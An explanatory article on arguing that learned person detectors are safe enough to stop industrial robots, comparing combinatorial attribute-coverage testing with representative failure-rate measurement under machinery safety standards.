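# Attribute-combination testing and unknown failures in human detection

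## What must a person detector prove, and what are the two ways to argue it?

A person detector is software that reports whether a person is present in a sensor's view. Modern detectors learn to recognise people from many labelled images rather than from written rules. Engineers would like to use them to stop dangerous machines. A robot that stops whenever somebody comes close, and otherwise runs at full speed, could work without a fence. But if the detector misses a worker, the robot keeps moving, so whoever installs it has to show beforehand that such misses will almost never happen.

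Attribute-combination testing is one way to argue that a person detector works. Engineers list the properties of people and scenes that could affect detection, such as pose, clothing, lighting and occlusion (something blocking the view), and test the detector on combinations of them. If it finds the person every time, they conclude that it works. Critics want a measured failure rate, because important failures may come from properties nobody thought to list, and passing these tests doesn't establish how often the detector will fail.

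### A robot arm that must stop

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a typical case from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A robot arm stands in a production hall where trained workers walk around it freely, sometimes carrying boxes, and driverless carts pass by with goods. The arm has to stop when a person comes near, but it may keep moving when a cart does, because a collision between the arm and a cart hurts nobody. Three ceiling cameras watch the area from different angles, and the detector outputs either "person detected" or "no person present".

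The conventional device for this job is a laser scanner, which stops the machine for any object that is large enough and reflects enough light, including carts. Testing one is fairly simple. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the international standard for such scanners, requires the device to detect a specified test piece anywhere in its zone with a minimum probability. For a flat scanning zone, the test piece is a cylinder of known diameter, which can stand in for a leg. The standard excludes devices that must tell one kind of object from another. Those are harder to test because no test piece can represent people in every posture and all kinds of work clothes.

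### Missed frames and dangerous misses

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector does not report a person who is present. Kurzidem and colleagues ran their detection model on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about 25%.

That miss rate does not mean that the arm would endanger a quarter of the workers who approach it. The team had filled the test set with difficult examples, including people who were partly hidden or fully covered. Each image is also a single frame of video, whereas a worker who walks in stays in view for many frames, and the detector only has to succeed soon enough for the arm to stop. A dangerous miss is one that lasts long enough for the machine to keep moving when it should have stopped.

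How long a detector can safely miss an object depends on the machine. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through an example with a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software, which remembers objects from one frame to the next, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more in a row lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered over a minute would be harmless. In car-following tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than how often the detector found the other vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detector was finding it about 75% of the time.

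This is why Kurzidem and colleagues do not rule out a detector that misses a worker in about 25% of frames. If the system overlooks a worker only when nine consecutive frames all fail, the probability is 0.2518 to the ninth power, or about four in a million. They note that this calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely.

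Consecutive frames are rarely independent, since they show the same worker in the same clothes and often in the same crouch. Detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings (*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, 2019), so failures cluster in time. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *The missing link* that errors due to rain or snow can count as independent from frame to frame, but errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car recur in every frame. In the robot hall, errors due to image noise could likewise count as independent, while those due to a fire-protection suit would recur.

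If misses are random and independent, a 25% frame miss rate gives about four dangerous misses in a million nine-frame sequences. If instead the detector never detects a quarter of the people and always detects everyone else, the frame miss rate is still 25%, but the probability of a dangerous miss is also 25%. That is roughly 60,000 times higher, and adding frames does not lower it. A frame-level miss rate alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. The natural unit to count is the entry, meaning one occasion on which a worker comes into the monitored area.

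(Waiting for more frames also costs distance. At 25 images a second, nine frames take 0.36 seconds, in which a worker at the 1.6 metres per second assumed by the Fraunhofer team walks nearly 60 centimetres closer.)

### What the standard allows per hour

Machine builders in Europe and elsewhere work to ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). It covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping the arm, and grades them by dangerous failures per hour on five performance levels from a to e. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurance, sets out the failure-rate band for each level and matches the bands to the safety integrity levels (SIL) of the parallel standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061. Levels b and c both fall in SIL 1, and level d corresponds to SIL 2.

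The required level follows from a risk assessment. According to IFA, it depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether somebody is in the danger zone often or for long periods (for instance, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether the person could still get out of the way. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, an article from the sensor manufacturer SICK, the older robot standard often required level d for all safety functions, while the revised ISO 10218-2 sets a level for each function according to its risk. The Fraunhofer team's assessment resulted in level b, which has a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Level d is still a common target for robots that share space with people, and its limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

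An hourly limit says nothing directly about a detector, which succeeds or fails when somebody comes in. To connect the two, multiply:

dangerous misses per hour = entries per hour × probability of a dangerous miss per entry

Suppose workers enter the robot's area ten times an hour, or ten million times in a million hours. To stay below one dangerous miss in a million hours, the detector must dangerously miss fewer than one entry in ten million.

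| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Limit per entry, at ten entries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 3 in 10 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million |

Even this allowance is lenient, because engineers normally add up the failure rates of all the parts that perform a safety function, so the detector has to share it with the rest of the stopping chain. But the formula is strict in another way, since it counts every dangerous miss as a dangerous failure, even when the arm happens to be pointing elsewhere.

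Kurzidem and colleagues compare their figure of four in a million, which applies to one sequence of nine frames, directly with the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, without converting it to an hourly rate. That works for a hall with at most two entries an hour. At ten entries an hour, the same detector would produce four dangerous misses per 100,000 hours, which is four times the limit for level b, and the team would need eleven frames instead of nine. All these figures hold only if the frames are independent.

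Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, do the full conversion, though with a different unit. Their system predicts where a person's joints will be and stops the robot if it could touch the person. It checks this every four milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. They multiply that number by the probability that a prediction fails and by the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact while the robot is moving. The result is an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside level d. Given their tests and assumptions, they can be 99.999% confident that the true rate is no higher.

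This impressive number doesn't settle the case of the robot arm. The system assumes that exactly one person is always in view, and the team left people entering and leaving for future work. They also call the figure necessary but not sufficient for level d, because the standard has further design requirements. IFA likewise says that, for the levels in general, the hourly figure must be accompanied by measures against systematic failures, which are faults built in from the start rather than random breakdowns of parts. If a detector never learned to recognise a crouching worker, that looks more like a built-in fault than a worn-out relay, so it isn't clear that hourly limits apply to such misses.

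### The hall and its oddities

The bound from Thumm and colleagues also depends on a simulation in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. The same system would have a higher failure rate in a busier workplace. Any such figure applies only to a particular pattern of use.

A detector's operational domain, which much of the literature calls the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For the Fraunhofer robot, the domain is an indoor production hall, described by its illumination, airborne particles, temperature, backgrounds and shadows, and by the people, vehicles and carried objects that move about in it. Each listed property is an attribute, and each of its settings is a value. For example, kneeling is a value of the attribute pose. A cell is a combination that includes one value for every attribute.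 If the only attributes were pose, clothing, illumination and occlusion, "kneeling, grey overalls, dim light, half hidden by a crate" would be a cell.

Combinations matter because attributes can interact in ways that are hard to predict. In one set of test images in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), the detector found a pedestrian in white trousers near a white car. When the experimenters changed only the type of car, keeping it white, the detector missed the pedestrian.

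The exposure profile is how often each condition occurs in actual use. It matters as much as the detector's weaknesses, because the overall miss probability is the sum, over all conditions, of the share of entries in which the condition occurs times the probability of a dangerous miss in that condition. Salay and colleagues base their safety argument for driving on this sum. Suppose that workers in the robot hall kneel in one entry in a hundred and that the detector dangerously misses one kneeling worker in ten thousand. Kneeling alone then contributes one dangerous miss per million entries, ten times the whole allowance for level d. If nobody ever knelt in the hall, this weakness would add nothing to the overall miss probability.

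There is also the long tail, a very large number of rare conditions whose combined probability is not negligible. For example, a worker might carry a sheet of polished steel or crawl out from under a tarpaulin. Suppose there are a thousand such conditions and each occurs in one entry in ten million. At ten entries an hour, any particular condition occurs about once a century, but one of the thousand occurs every six weeks. A detector that always failed on just one of them would use up the full level d allowance.

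Some of these oddities will involve an unlisted factor, a property that affects detection but is not among the listed attributes. Kurzidem and colleagues expect such factors to turn up, including conditions that developers first thought irrelevant or did not know about. They propose adding these to the domain description as they are discovered.

### Two arguments for the same detector

The coverage argument is that every relevant combination was tested and passed, so no condition remains in the domain in which the detector would fail. Its proponents treat the domain as a set of combinations and try to leave no gaps in it. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes the method as a use of set theory where machine learning usually relies on probability theory. In practice engineers divide continuous attributes such as brightness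 into ranges, strike out combinations that cannot occur, and check which of the remaining ones their tests contain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) sets out a procedure of this sort in response to guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, which anticipates tests that cover the whole domain. Several of the research teams in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) also use combinations to judge or generate tests for a vehicle's perception. Since the full number of cells is usually too large, testers often settle for a compact list, called a covering array, that contains every combination of a few attributes at a time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, has six attributes that would make 2,430 cells, and reduces them to 25 scenarios said to cover every pair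 of values. (Its six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles already make thirty pairs, so some pairs must have dropped out along the way.)

The failure-rate argument starts from the allowance of one entry in ten million. That figure is a probability under the conditions of actual use, and the argument's proponents hold that only trials representative of use can support it. The tester should take entries as they come in the hall, or draw a sample with the same exposure profile, then count the dangerous misses and calculate an upper bound. Salay and colleagues likewise require a representative sample of test data for their own bound. The trials must also be separate. Thumm and colleagues test on overlapping stretches of motion, with neighbouring stretches sharing 49 of their 50 poses, so they reduce the number of trials in their calculation. On this view, a list of passed cells, however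 long, contains kneeling workers in whatever proportion the tester chose, which may differ from the proportion in the hall. A representative sample needs no list, because the worker with the sheet of steel turns up in it as often as in real life, even if nobody has thought of steel, provided the sample has enough entries to include such a worker at all.

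## How are attributes combined into a test set, and how big does it get?

Testers list the attributes, divide them into values and rule out impossible combinations. From these, a program generates the covering array, a table in which each row contains one value for each attribute. Someone must then stage, render or find an image for each row and run the detector on it.

The method comes from conventional software testing. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attributes are operating system, browser, network and database. These attributes have 34 valid combinations, but nine tests cover every permitted pair of values.

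### Eight attributes, 51,840 cells

For the robot arm, suppose the testers settle on these attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Pose (6) | standing, walking, bending, kneeling, sitting, lying |
| Clothing (5) | grey overalls, dark work clothes, high-visibility vest, white coat, fire-protection suit |
| Lighting (4) | bright, normal, dim, glare |
| Occlusion (4) | none, a quarter hidden, half hidden, three quarters hidden |
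| Distance from camera (4) | under 2 m, 2–4 m, 4–6 m, over 6 m |
| Orientation (3) | facing the camera, side-on, facing away |
| Carried object (3) | nothing, box, ladder |
| Background (3) | bare floor, machinery, stacked goods |

Multiplying the number of values for each attribute gives 51,840 cells. If a crew needed ten minutes to stage each one, the full set would take 8,640 hours, or more than four working years.

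Testers have to use judgement when dividing an attribute into values. Distance is continuous, for example, so they have to assume that any distance between two and four metres will serve equally well in a test. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) call this the uniformity hypothesis in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. In conventional testing, it means that every value in a range gives the same result, so a braking system that passes at 3.1 km/h will also pass at 4.9 km/h. For learned systems, they weaken it to the same probability of failure and advise testers to keep splitting values until they expect that to hold. This is a strong assumption for "kneeling", which covers both a worker tying a shoelace and another reaching under a conveyor.

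Testers also write rules, called constraints, against impossible combinations. They might decide that nobody carries a ladder while lying down. That rule removes 2,880 cells, though only one pair of values. It is probably a bad rule, because a worker who has fallen with a ladder may well be lying underneath it, and once the rule is in place the generator will never produce that case. (The figures below leave constraints out.)

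### Why so few tests can contain every pair

Pairwise coverage requires each value of each attribute to appear at least once with each value of every other attribute, which is much less than covering every cell. Pose and clothing have 6 × 5 = 30 such pairs of values, pose and lighting have 24, and all 28 pairs of attributes have 444 in total. Three-way coverage involves 3,490 triples of values.

One test covers many pairs of values. The row "kneeling, grey overalls, dim, half hidden, 4–6 m, side-on, box, machinery" pairs kneeling with the seven values after it, grey overalls with the six after that, and so on down to box with machinery, for a total of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 pairs.

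Covering all 444 pairs takes at least 30 tests, because pose and clothing alone have 30 pairs and each test shows only one pose in one set of clothes. If no test had to repeat a pair, 16 tests would be enough. In general, as Qin and colleagues note, the minimum for pairs is the product of the two largest numbers of values, and for triples it is the product of the three largest, here 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. Generators often produce somewhat more tests than the minimum.

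At ten minutes a scene, 30 tests take five hours and cover less than 0.06% of the cells. A detector might fail only when somebody kneels in grey overalls in dim light. A 30-row array combines kneeling with grey overalls exactly once, under one of the four kinds of lighting, so if the lighting is assigned at random, the array has a three in four chance of missing the failure. A three-way array would certainly include this triple, but could miss a failure that also needed a particular background. Stopping at pairs or triples therefore relies on the interaction rule, the finding that most failures of conventional software need only one or two conditions.

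The method's other attraction is how slowly the number of tests grows as the list gets longer. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the exact number for attributes with two values, such as on-off switches in a cockpit. For k switches, it is the smallest N for which

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and the brackets mean rounding up. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, but six tests contain every pair. Ten tests are enough for 126 switches, and 14 tests for 1,716.

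If each test is a row, each switch is a column of ons and offs. If two columns each have as many ons as offs, together they contain all four combinations of on and off unless they are identical or exact opposites. Six tests allow 20 such balanced columns, ten of which remain after dropping one from each pair of opposites. Each further test nearly doubles the number of usable columns, so doubling the number of switches requires only about one more test. The number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

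Something similar holds when attributes have more values. In the robot example, a randomly chosen cell has at least a one in 30 chance of containing any given pair. So some cell always contains at least a thirtieth of the pairs still missing, and a program that keeps picking the cell with the most missing pairs reduces the number left by at least that fraction each time. Doubling the number of attributes roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and this procedure can cover the added pairs with about 40 extra tests, whether the list goes from eight attributes to 16 or from 80 to 160.

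More attributes are cheap, then, but more values are not. A ninth attribute with three values would triple the number of cells to 155,520 and leave the minimum at 30 tests. Splitting pose into 12 values instead of six would double the minimum to 60. This gives testers a reason to list many attributes and cut each one coarsely, although coarse values are exactly where the uniformity hypothesis is least believable. (With constraints the smallest array also becomes hard to find. According to Serra and colleagues, forbidding even some pairs makes the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is both fast and always exact.)

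The guarantee from covering every pair also depends on how the testers define the attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. In the robot example, the testers could merge pose and orientation into one attribute with 18 values, such as "kneeling, facing away". The minimum would rise to 18 × 5 = 90 tests, and pairwise coverage would include every combination of pose, orientation and clothing, which previously counted as a triple. Readers therefore need the attribute list to interpret a claim of pairwise coverage.

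### From a row to an image

Each row of the array describes a scene that the crew would stage in the hall, for example by dressing somebody in grey overalls, dimming the lights and pushing a crate in front of them. For a machine that must stop, each row should be a short sequence in which the person enters the area, because a single frame cannot show a dangerous miss.

Test images can instead be rendered. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe a German railway project that turns abstract tests into 3D scenes of obstacles near the track. Because the software places the objects, nobody has to label the images by hand.

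Image generators can also work from a written description, but they don't always follow it. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) describes generating aerial images from a list of attributes such as season, weather and vehicle colour. The method samples the values evenly, but defects in the generated images leave some values underrepresented, and a second round of image editing has to correct this. Testers who use such images need to check each one against its row in the array. If the row specifies a kneeling worker and the image shows one bending, the test set no longer contains all the pairs it should.

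However the image is obtained, it will also have hundreds of features that are not in the row, such as the worker's hair, the colour of the crate or a reflection on the floor. The array does not vary these systematically.

### The first full application to camera images

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch applied the whole procedure to computer vision, apparently for the first time. Their example was a child crossing the road in front of a car at an intersection with traffic lights. Seven attributes described the surroundings, including time of day, fog and street condition. Three more described whether the person was an adult or a child, whether they were a pedestrian, jogger or cyclist, and whether their contrast with the background was high or low.

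These ten attributes span 11,520 cells, or "states" in the paper's terms. One constraint, that a wet or icy road always produces reflections, removed 2,304 of them and left 9,216. PICT, an open-source generator, then produced 21 tests that cover all 321 permitted pairs of values, and 73 tests that cover all permitted triples. The set for pairs is close to the smallest possible, since the two attributes with the most values have five and four, and covering their combinations takes at least 20 tests.

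The team already had eight scenarios from earlier simulation work. These contained 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT still needed 15 more tests to complete the set, so reusing the eight scenarios saved only six tests.

They also compared the array with random selection, meant to imitate data collected without a plan. Over 100 runs, sets of 21 random tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3.2. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Similarly, in the robot example, 30 randomly chosen cells would leave out about 75 of the 444 pairs.

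This makes the covering array look useful but not indispensable. If images are easy to produce, a tester can draw a few hundred cells at random and get nearly the same pairwise coverage. The array's advantage is larger when each test takes time in a real hall, or when the comparison is with real recordings. Random selection from the model gives each value a fair chance, so snow appears in about a fifth of the tests, whereas someone recording on unplanned drives might wait months for it.

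The number of tests grows quickly with larger combinations. The table below lists the minimum for the robot example and the numbers PICT generated for the intersection.

| Values combined (t) | Robot area: combinations | Robot area: minimum tests | Intersection: combinations | Intersection: tests generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 444 | 30 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 3,490 | 120 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 17,003 | 480 | 9,866 | 210 |
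| 5 | 52,590 | 1,920 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 100,872 | 5,760 | 60,704 | 1,224 |

At t = 8, PICT generated 4,393 tests for the intersection, nearly half of all permitted states. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests testing all five-way to seven-way combinations for high assurance. For the robot area, that requires at least 1,920 tests for five-way combinations and at least 17,280, a third of all cells, for seven-way combinations. The method keeps test sets small mostly by stopping at pairs or triples.

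Among Bosch's larger models, one of roads with seven attributes needed 185 pairwise tests, and one of lanes with eight needed 210. The combined model had 1.8 trillion states but needed only 420 tests. That is about twice as many as either model needed alone, probably because each had one attribute with around 20 values, and the tests had to pair every value of one with every value of the other. When the team later added road friction as a sixteenth attribute, a newly generated test set was the same size.

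These experiments check whether the method produces test sets of a practical size, not whether a detector passes them. Gladisch and colleagues say explicitly that they care about each test's result rather than an aggregate statistic, so they clearly favor the coverage argument.

### Measuring coverage in images that already exist

Most developers already have a large collection of images and want to know what is missing from it. Combinatorial coverage answers this with a proportion:

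t-way coverage = t-way combinations that occur in the data ÷ t-way combinations that are possible

Take three attributes with two values each: standing or kneeling, bright or dim, empty-handed or carrying a box. Each of the three pairs of attributes has four pairs of values, so there are 12 in all. Suppose the training data contains three kinds of image:

- standing, bright, empty-handed
- standing, dim, carrying a box
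- kneeling, bright, carrying a box

Each image contributes three pairs and no pair repeats, so pairwise coverage is 9/12, or 75%. The missing pairs are kneeling in dim light, kneeling empty-handed, and being empty-handed in dim light. One more image, of an empty-handed worker kneeling in dim light, would cover all three.

A single overall percentage can hide poor coverage of one pair of attributes. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four on-off attributes in which the tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%, but only two of the four combinations for one pair of attributes. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker therefore recommend reporting the worst-covered pair of attributes as well as the total.

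Learned detectors raise a further question, which is whether the test images contain anything that the training images did not. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for comparing two datasets in this way, now known as set-difference coverage:

set-difference coverage = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data

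Suppose the test data for the small example consists of two empty-handed workers, one kneeling in dim light and the other standing in bright light. Together they contain six pairs. The kneeling worker's three pairs are absent from the training data and the standing worker's three are present, so the set difference is 3/6, or 50%. It would be zero if every pair in the test data also appeared in the training data. The result depends on the direction of the comparison. Six of the nine pairs in the training data are absent from the test data, so the set difference in that direction is 67%.

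Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar combinations are harder to recognise. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a network trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

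Whether this worked depended on the choice of attributes. The researchers used the digit itself, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark the image was, and a fourth attribute that a separate neural network derived from the image's overall appearance. In early experiments without the fourth attribute, they found no correlation between coverage and error. Rotating a digit made it much harder to read but hardly changed its loops or darkness, so coverage based on the other three attributes did not reflect the added difficulty.

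Gladisch and colleagues measured public driving datasets whose images had no detailed labels for weather, pose or clothing. They instead used the classes of object marked in each image, such as person, bus or tunnel, and treated each class as an attribute with two values, present or absent.

| Dataset | Images | Object classes | Possible pairs | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
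| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

PICT could have covered all the Cityscapes pairs with 13 tests, but more than 2,000 real images missed about a tenth of them. Most of this gap comes from the labels. Three of the 34 classes (the camera car itself, licence plates, and areas outside the region of interest) had the same value in every training image, and a class with a fixed value misses at least half of its pairs with every other class. These three classes account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. Without them, coverage would be about 98%.

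Coverage of 98% would mean that the images include, for example, some with a person and a bus, some with only a person, some with only a bus, and some with neither. The figure would not depend on whether the person was kneeling, wearing dark clothes or half hidden by the bus, so it would be of little use for judging how well the images test person detection. To measure coverage for the robot arm, someone would first have to label every image with the eight attributes in the table.

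### Work since 2024

Much of the later work tries to make these measures more useful for learned systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a joint project between NIST and Virginia Tech, which held the project's first workshop in September 2024. NIST's *Downloadable tools* (2024) offers free programs for generating covering arrays, measuring a dataset's coverage and comparing how often combinations occur in two datasets. In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies a coverage check to simulated near-collisions.

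Some researchers have studied which attributes belong on the list. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a procedure from 2024 that removes one combination from the training data, trains a new model without it, and compares the model's results on test images with and without that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, the average image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day all mattered. Season affected only how many aircraft the model found, and the steepest viewing angle had no effect. This procedure is a much better way to choose attributes than intuition, but it can only rank attributes that somebody has already recorded, and it requires training a new model for each combination.

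Ordinary coverage counts a combination as covered if it occurs even once, but another line of research measures how often it occurs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so a single image of a kneeling worker in dim light may have no influence on it. In a pilot study, they measured how often each combination occurred in training data and how imbalances affected several classical machine learning algorithms. Imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always help. So there is no rule yet for how many examples of a combination are enough.

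A covering array gives rare and common conditions similar weight, so accuracy measured on it can differ from accuracy in real use. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested this on a classifier of pedestrian attributes that was about 95.5% accurate according to its developers. Test images spread evenly over the combinations gave a clearly different figure. Choosing images so that each value occurred about as often as in reality brought the result much closer to the developers' figure, and accounting for dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) develops this into a full method that assigns each value a probability of occurring and draws tests accordingly. Its example is obstacle detection for trains. The resulting test set can be used to estimate accuracy, which a covering array alone cannot, but the quality of the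 estimate depends on how well the probabilities match the real railway.

*M$^3$-Test* runs a complete library of image and text variations, then checks which failures a reduced set of tests would have found and which it would have missed. Testers of the robot arm could do the same in simulation, since rendering 51,840 scenes is a modest job for a computer, though nobody could stage that many in a production hall. They could then count how many of the failing cells a 30-row or 120-row array would have caught.

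## Why might testing small combinations be enough, and does that hold for learned detectors?

A 30-row pairwise array for the robot area leaves more than 99.9% of the cells untested. Testers can draw conclusions about the untested cells only if failures follow a pattern. In conventional software, failures seem to follow the interaction rule, with most needing only one or two conditions. Testers have much less reason to expect the same pattern from a learned detector.

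### The argument and its premises

The claim that a passed t-way covering array rules out failure needs four premises:

- Triggers are small. Every failure comes from a combination of at most t listed values, and the detector fails in every cell that contains this combination.
- Cells are uniform. All scenes in a cell give the same result.
- Coverage is complete. The tests contain every possible combination of t values.
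- Failures are visible. If a test fails, the tester notices.

Suppose the detector passes every test but would still fail in some scene. That scene's cell contains a trigger of at most t values. Since coverage is complete, at least one test contains the same trigger, so the detector fails in that test's cell too. Cells are uniform, so the detector must have failed the test itself, and the tester must have noticed. But every test passed, so no such scene exists.

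Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call such testing "effectively exhaustive" in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). They prefer "pseudo-exhaustive" when testers have to divide continuous quantities into ranges, which is almost always necessary, because the result then depends on the uniformity hypothesis.

A program can check that the tests cover every small combination. A person detector's failures are also easy to recognize, because the tester put the worker in the scene and knows the right answer. This is an advantage over other software, for which *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) describes working out the correct output for every test as the most glaring practical problem. Whether small combinations are enough for the robot arm therefore depends on whether only a few attributes are needed to trigger each failure, and whether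 the detector gives the same result for all scenes that share a tested combination.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also require that the software's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events. A detector that processes one image at a time meets this condition, but one that tracks people across frames may not. It might keep tracking a worker who kneels in full view but lose one who walks behind a crate, kneels and then reappears. Testers can also cover the order of events. Kuhn's slides *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (2016) show ten tests that together contain every possible order of any three out of six events, whereas testing every full sequence would take 720 tests. None of the eight attributes for the robot area describes the order of events.

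### How many conditions software failures need

The evidence that small combinations of conditions can trigger failures comes mostly from failure reports. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count the conditions needed to produce each failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two, and any pairwise test set that includes these values will find the fault.

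They bring together reports on the software in recalled medical devices, early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, and a large NASA system for managing scientific data. In later experiments, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker tested 41 versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance module in which other researchers had planted faults. Kuhn also describes 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks. These tests covered every combination of the chosen values, so the researchers could check how many of the failures a smaller set would have found.

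| Software | Evidence | Found by covering pairs | Largest combination needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% | 4 |
| Browser and web server | Bug reports | Over 70% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | 93% | No more than 6 |
| Collision-avoidance module | 41 versions with planted faults | 53% | 5 |
| Browser events | 72 failures in exhaustive tests | 38% | 4 |

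The database held 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, but only 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions each failure required. If complicated failures are harder to describe, they would be overrepresented among the other 233, and the recall counts would be too low. The browser and server counts may be too high. When a report left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, the researchers counted it, so some of the failures with a count of six may need fewer.

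Failure reports only include failures somebody noticed. A failure that needs eight conditions might go unnoticed for years, so its absence from the records is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The browser-event experiment is more convincing because its full set of tests would have revealed failures that needed larger combinations of the chosen values. A four-way array of 1,818 tests found all 72 failures.

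In that experiment, a tester who increased t until the results stopped changing would have stopped too early, at triples. The pairwise array found 27 failures. Moving to triples added 640 tests but found no new failures, and moving to four-way combinations found the other 45.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that testers can never know in advance how many conditions must combine to cause a system's failures, and they call for many more studies of other classes of software. They propose looking at the failure history of similar systems and testing combinations slightly larger than any involved in those failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the institute's current page on the rule, recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

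### Is pairwise testing enough?

Pairwise testing is much more common than testing at higher strengths, but some testers think its reputation is undeserved. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, call it "a best practice that isn't". Bach likes combinatorial testing in general but objects to the hype about pairs.

The experiments give some support to this. Testing pairs found only about half of the planted faults in the collision-avoidance module and fewer than half of the browser failures. In another of Kuhn's examples, testers looked for settings that would lock up a simulated computer network. A pairwise array of 28 tests found none, while sets of 28 random tests found between 0.25 and 0.75 on average. With 752 tests, the four-way array found 14 and random tests found 10 to 13.

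The usual answer is to raise t, and Kuhn, Lei and Kacker agree that pairwise testing is insufficient. A higher t covers failures that need three or more listed conditions. The extra tests are quick to run on a computer, and Kuhn, Lei and Kacker generated and ran 17,000 for the collision-avoidance module in a few minutes. They are slow when a crew has to stage them. In the robot area, at ten minutes a scene, four-way coverage would take at least 80 hours and six-way coverage at least 960.

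Raising t also doesn't help when the test values are badly chosen. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and the software failed to convert the larger number. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count this as a single-condition failure. Testing one value at a time would have found it if the tests had included a high enough velocity, and without such a value an array of any strength would have missed it.

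### Branches in code, and what networks have instead

Kuhn suggests that failures depend on few conditions because most decisions in programs depend on few conditions. Programmers seldom write branches with seven conditions. A program might run a block of code only if altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A mistake in that block has no effect until both conditions hold, so the resulting failure involves two conditions.

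To check this, Kuhn examined 7,685 branch conditions in avionics software. The number of conditions per branch had a similar distribution to the number of conditions per failure in untested software. Testing and use then remove the easy failures, so the failure distribution changes over time. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, model this change using the distribution of branch conditions and the proportion of combinations already tested. The model closely reproduces the observed failure data. This doesn't prove that branches cause the pattern, but they are a sensible explanation and a reason to expect the same pattern in other ordinary programs.

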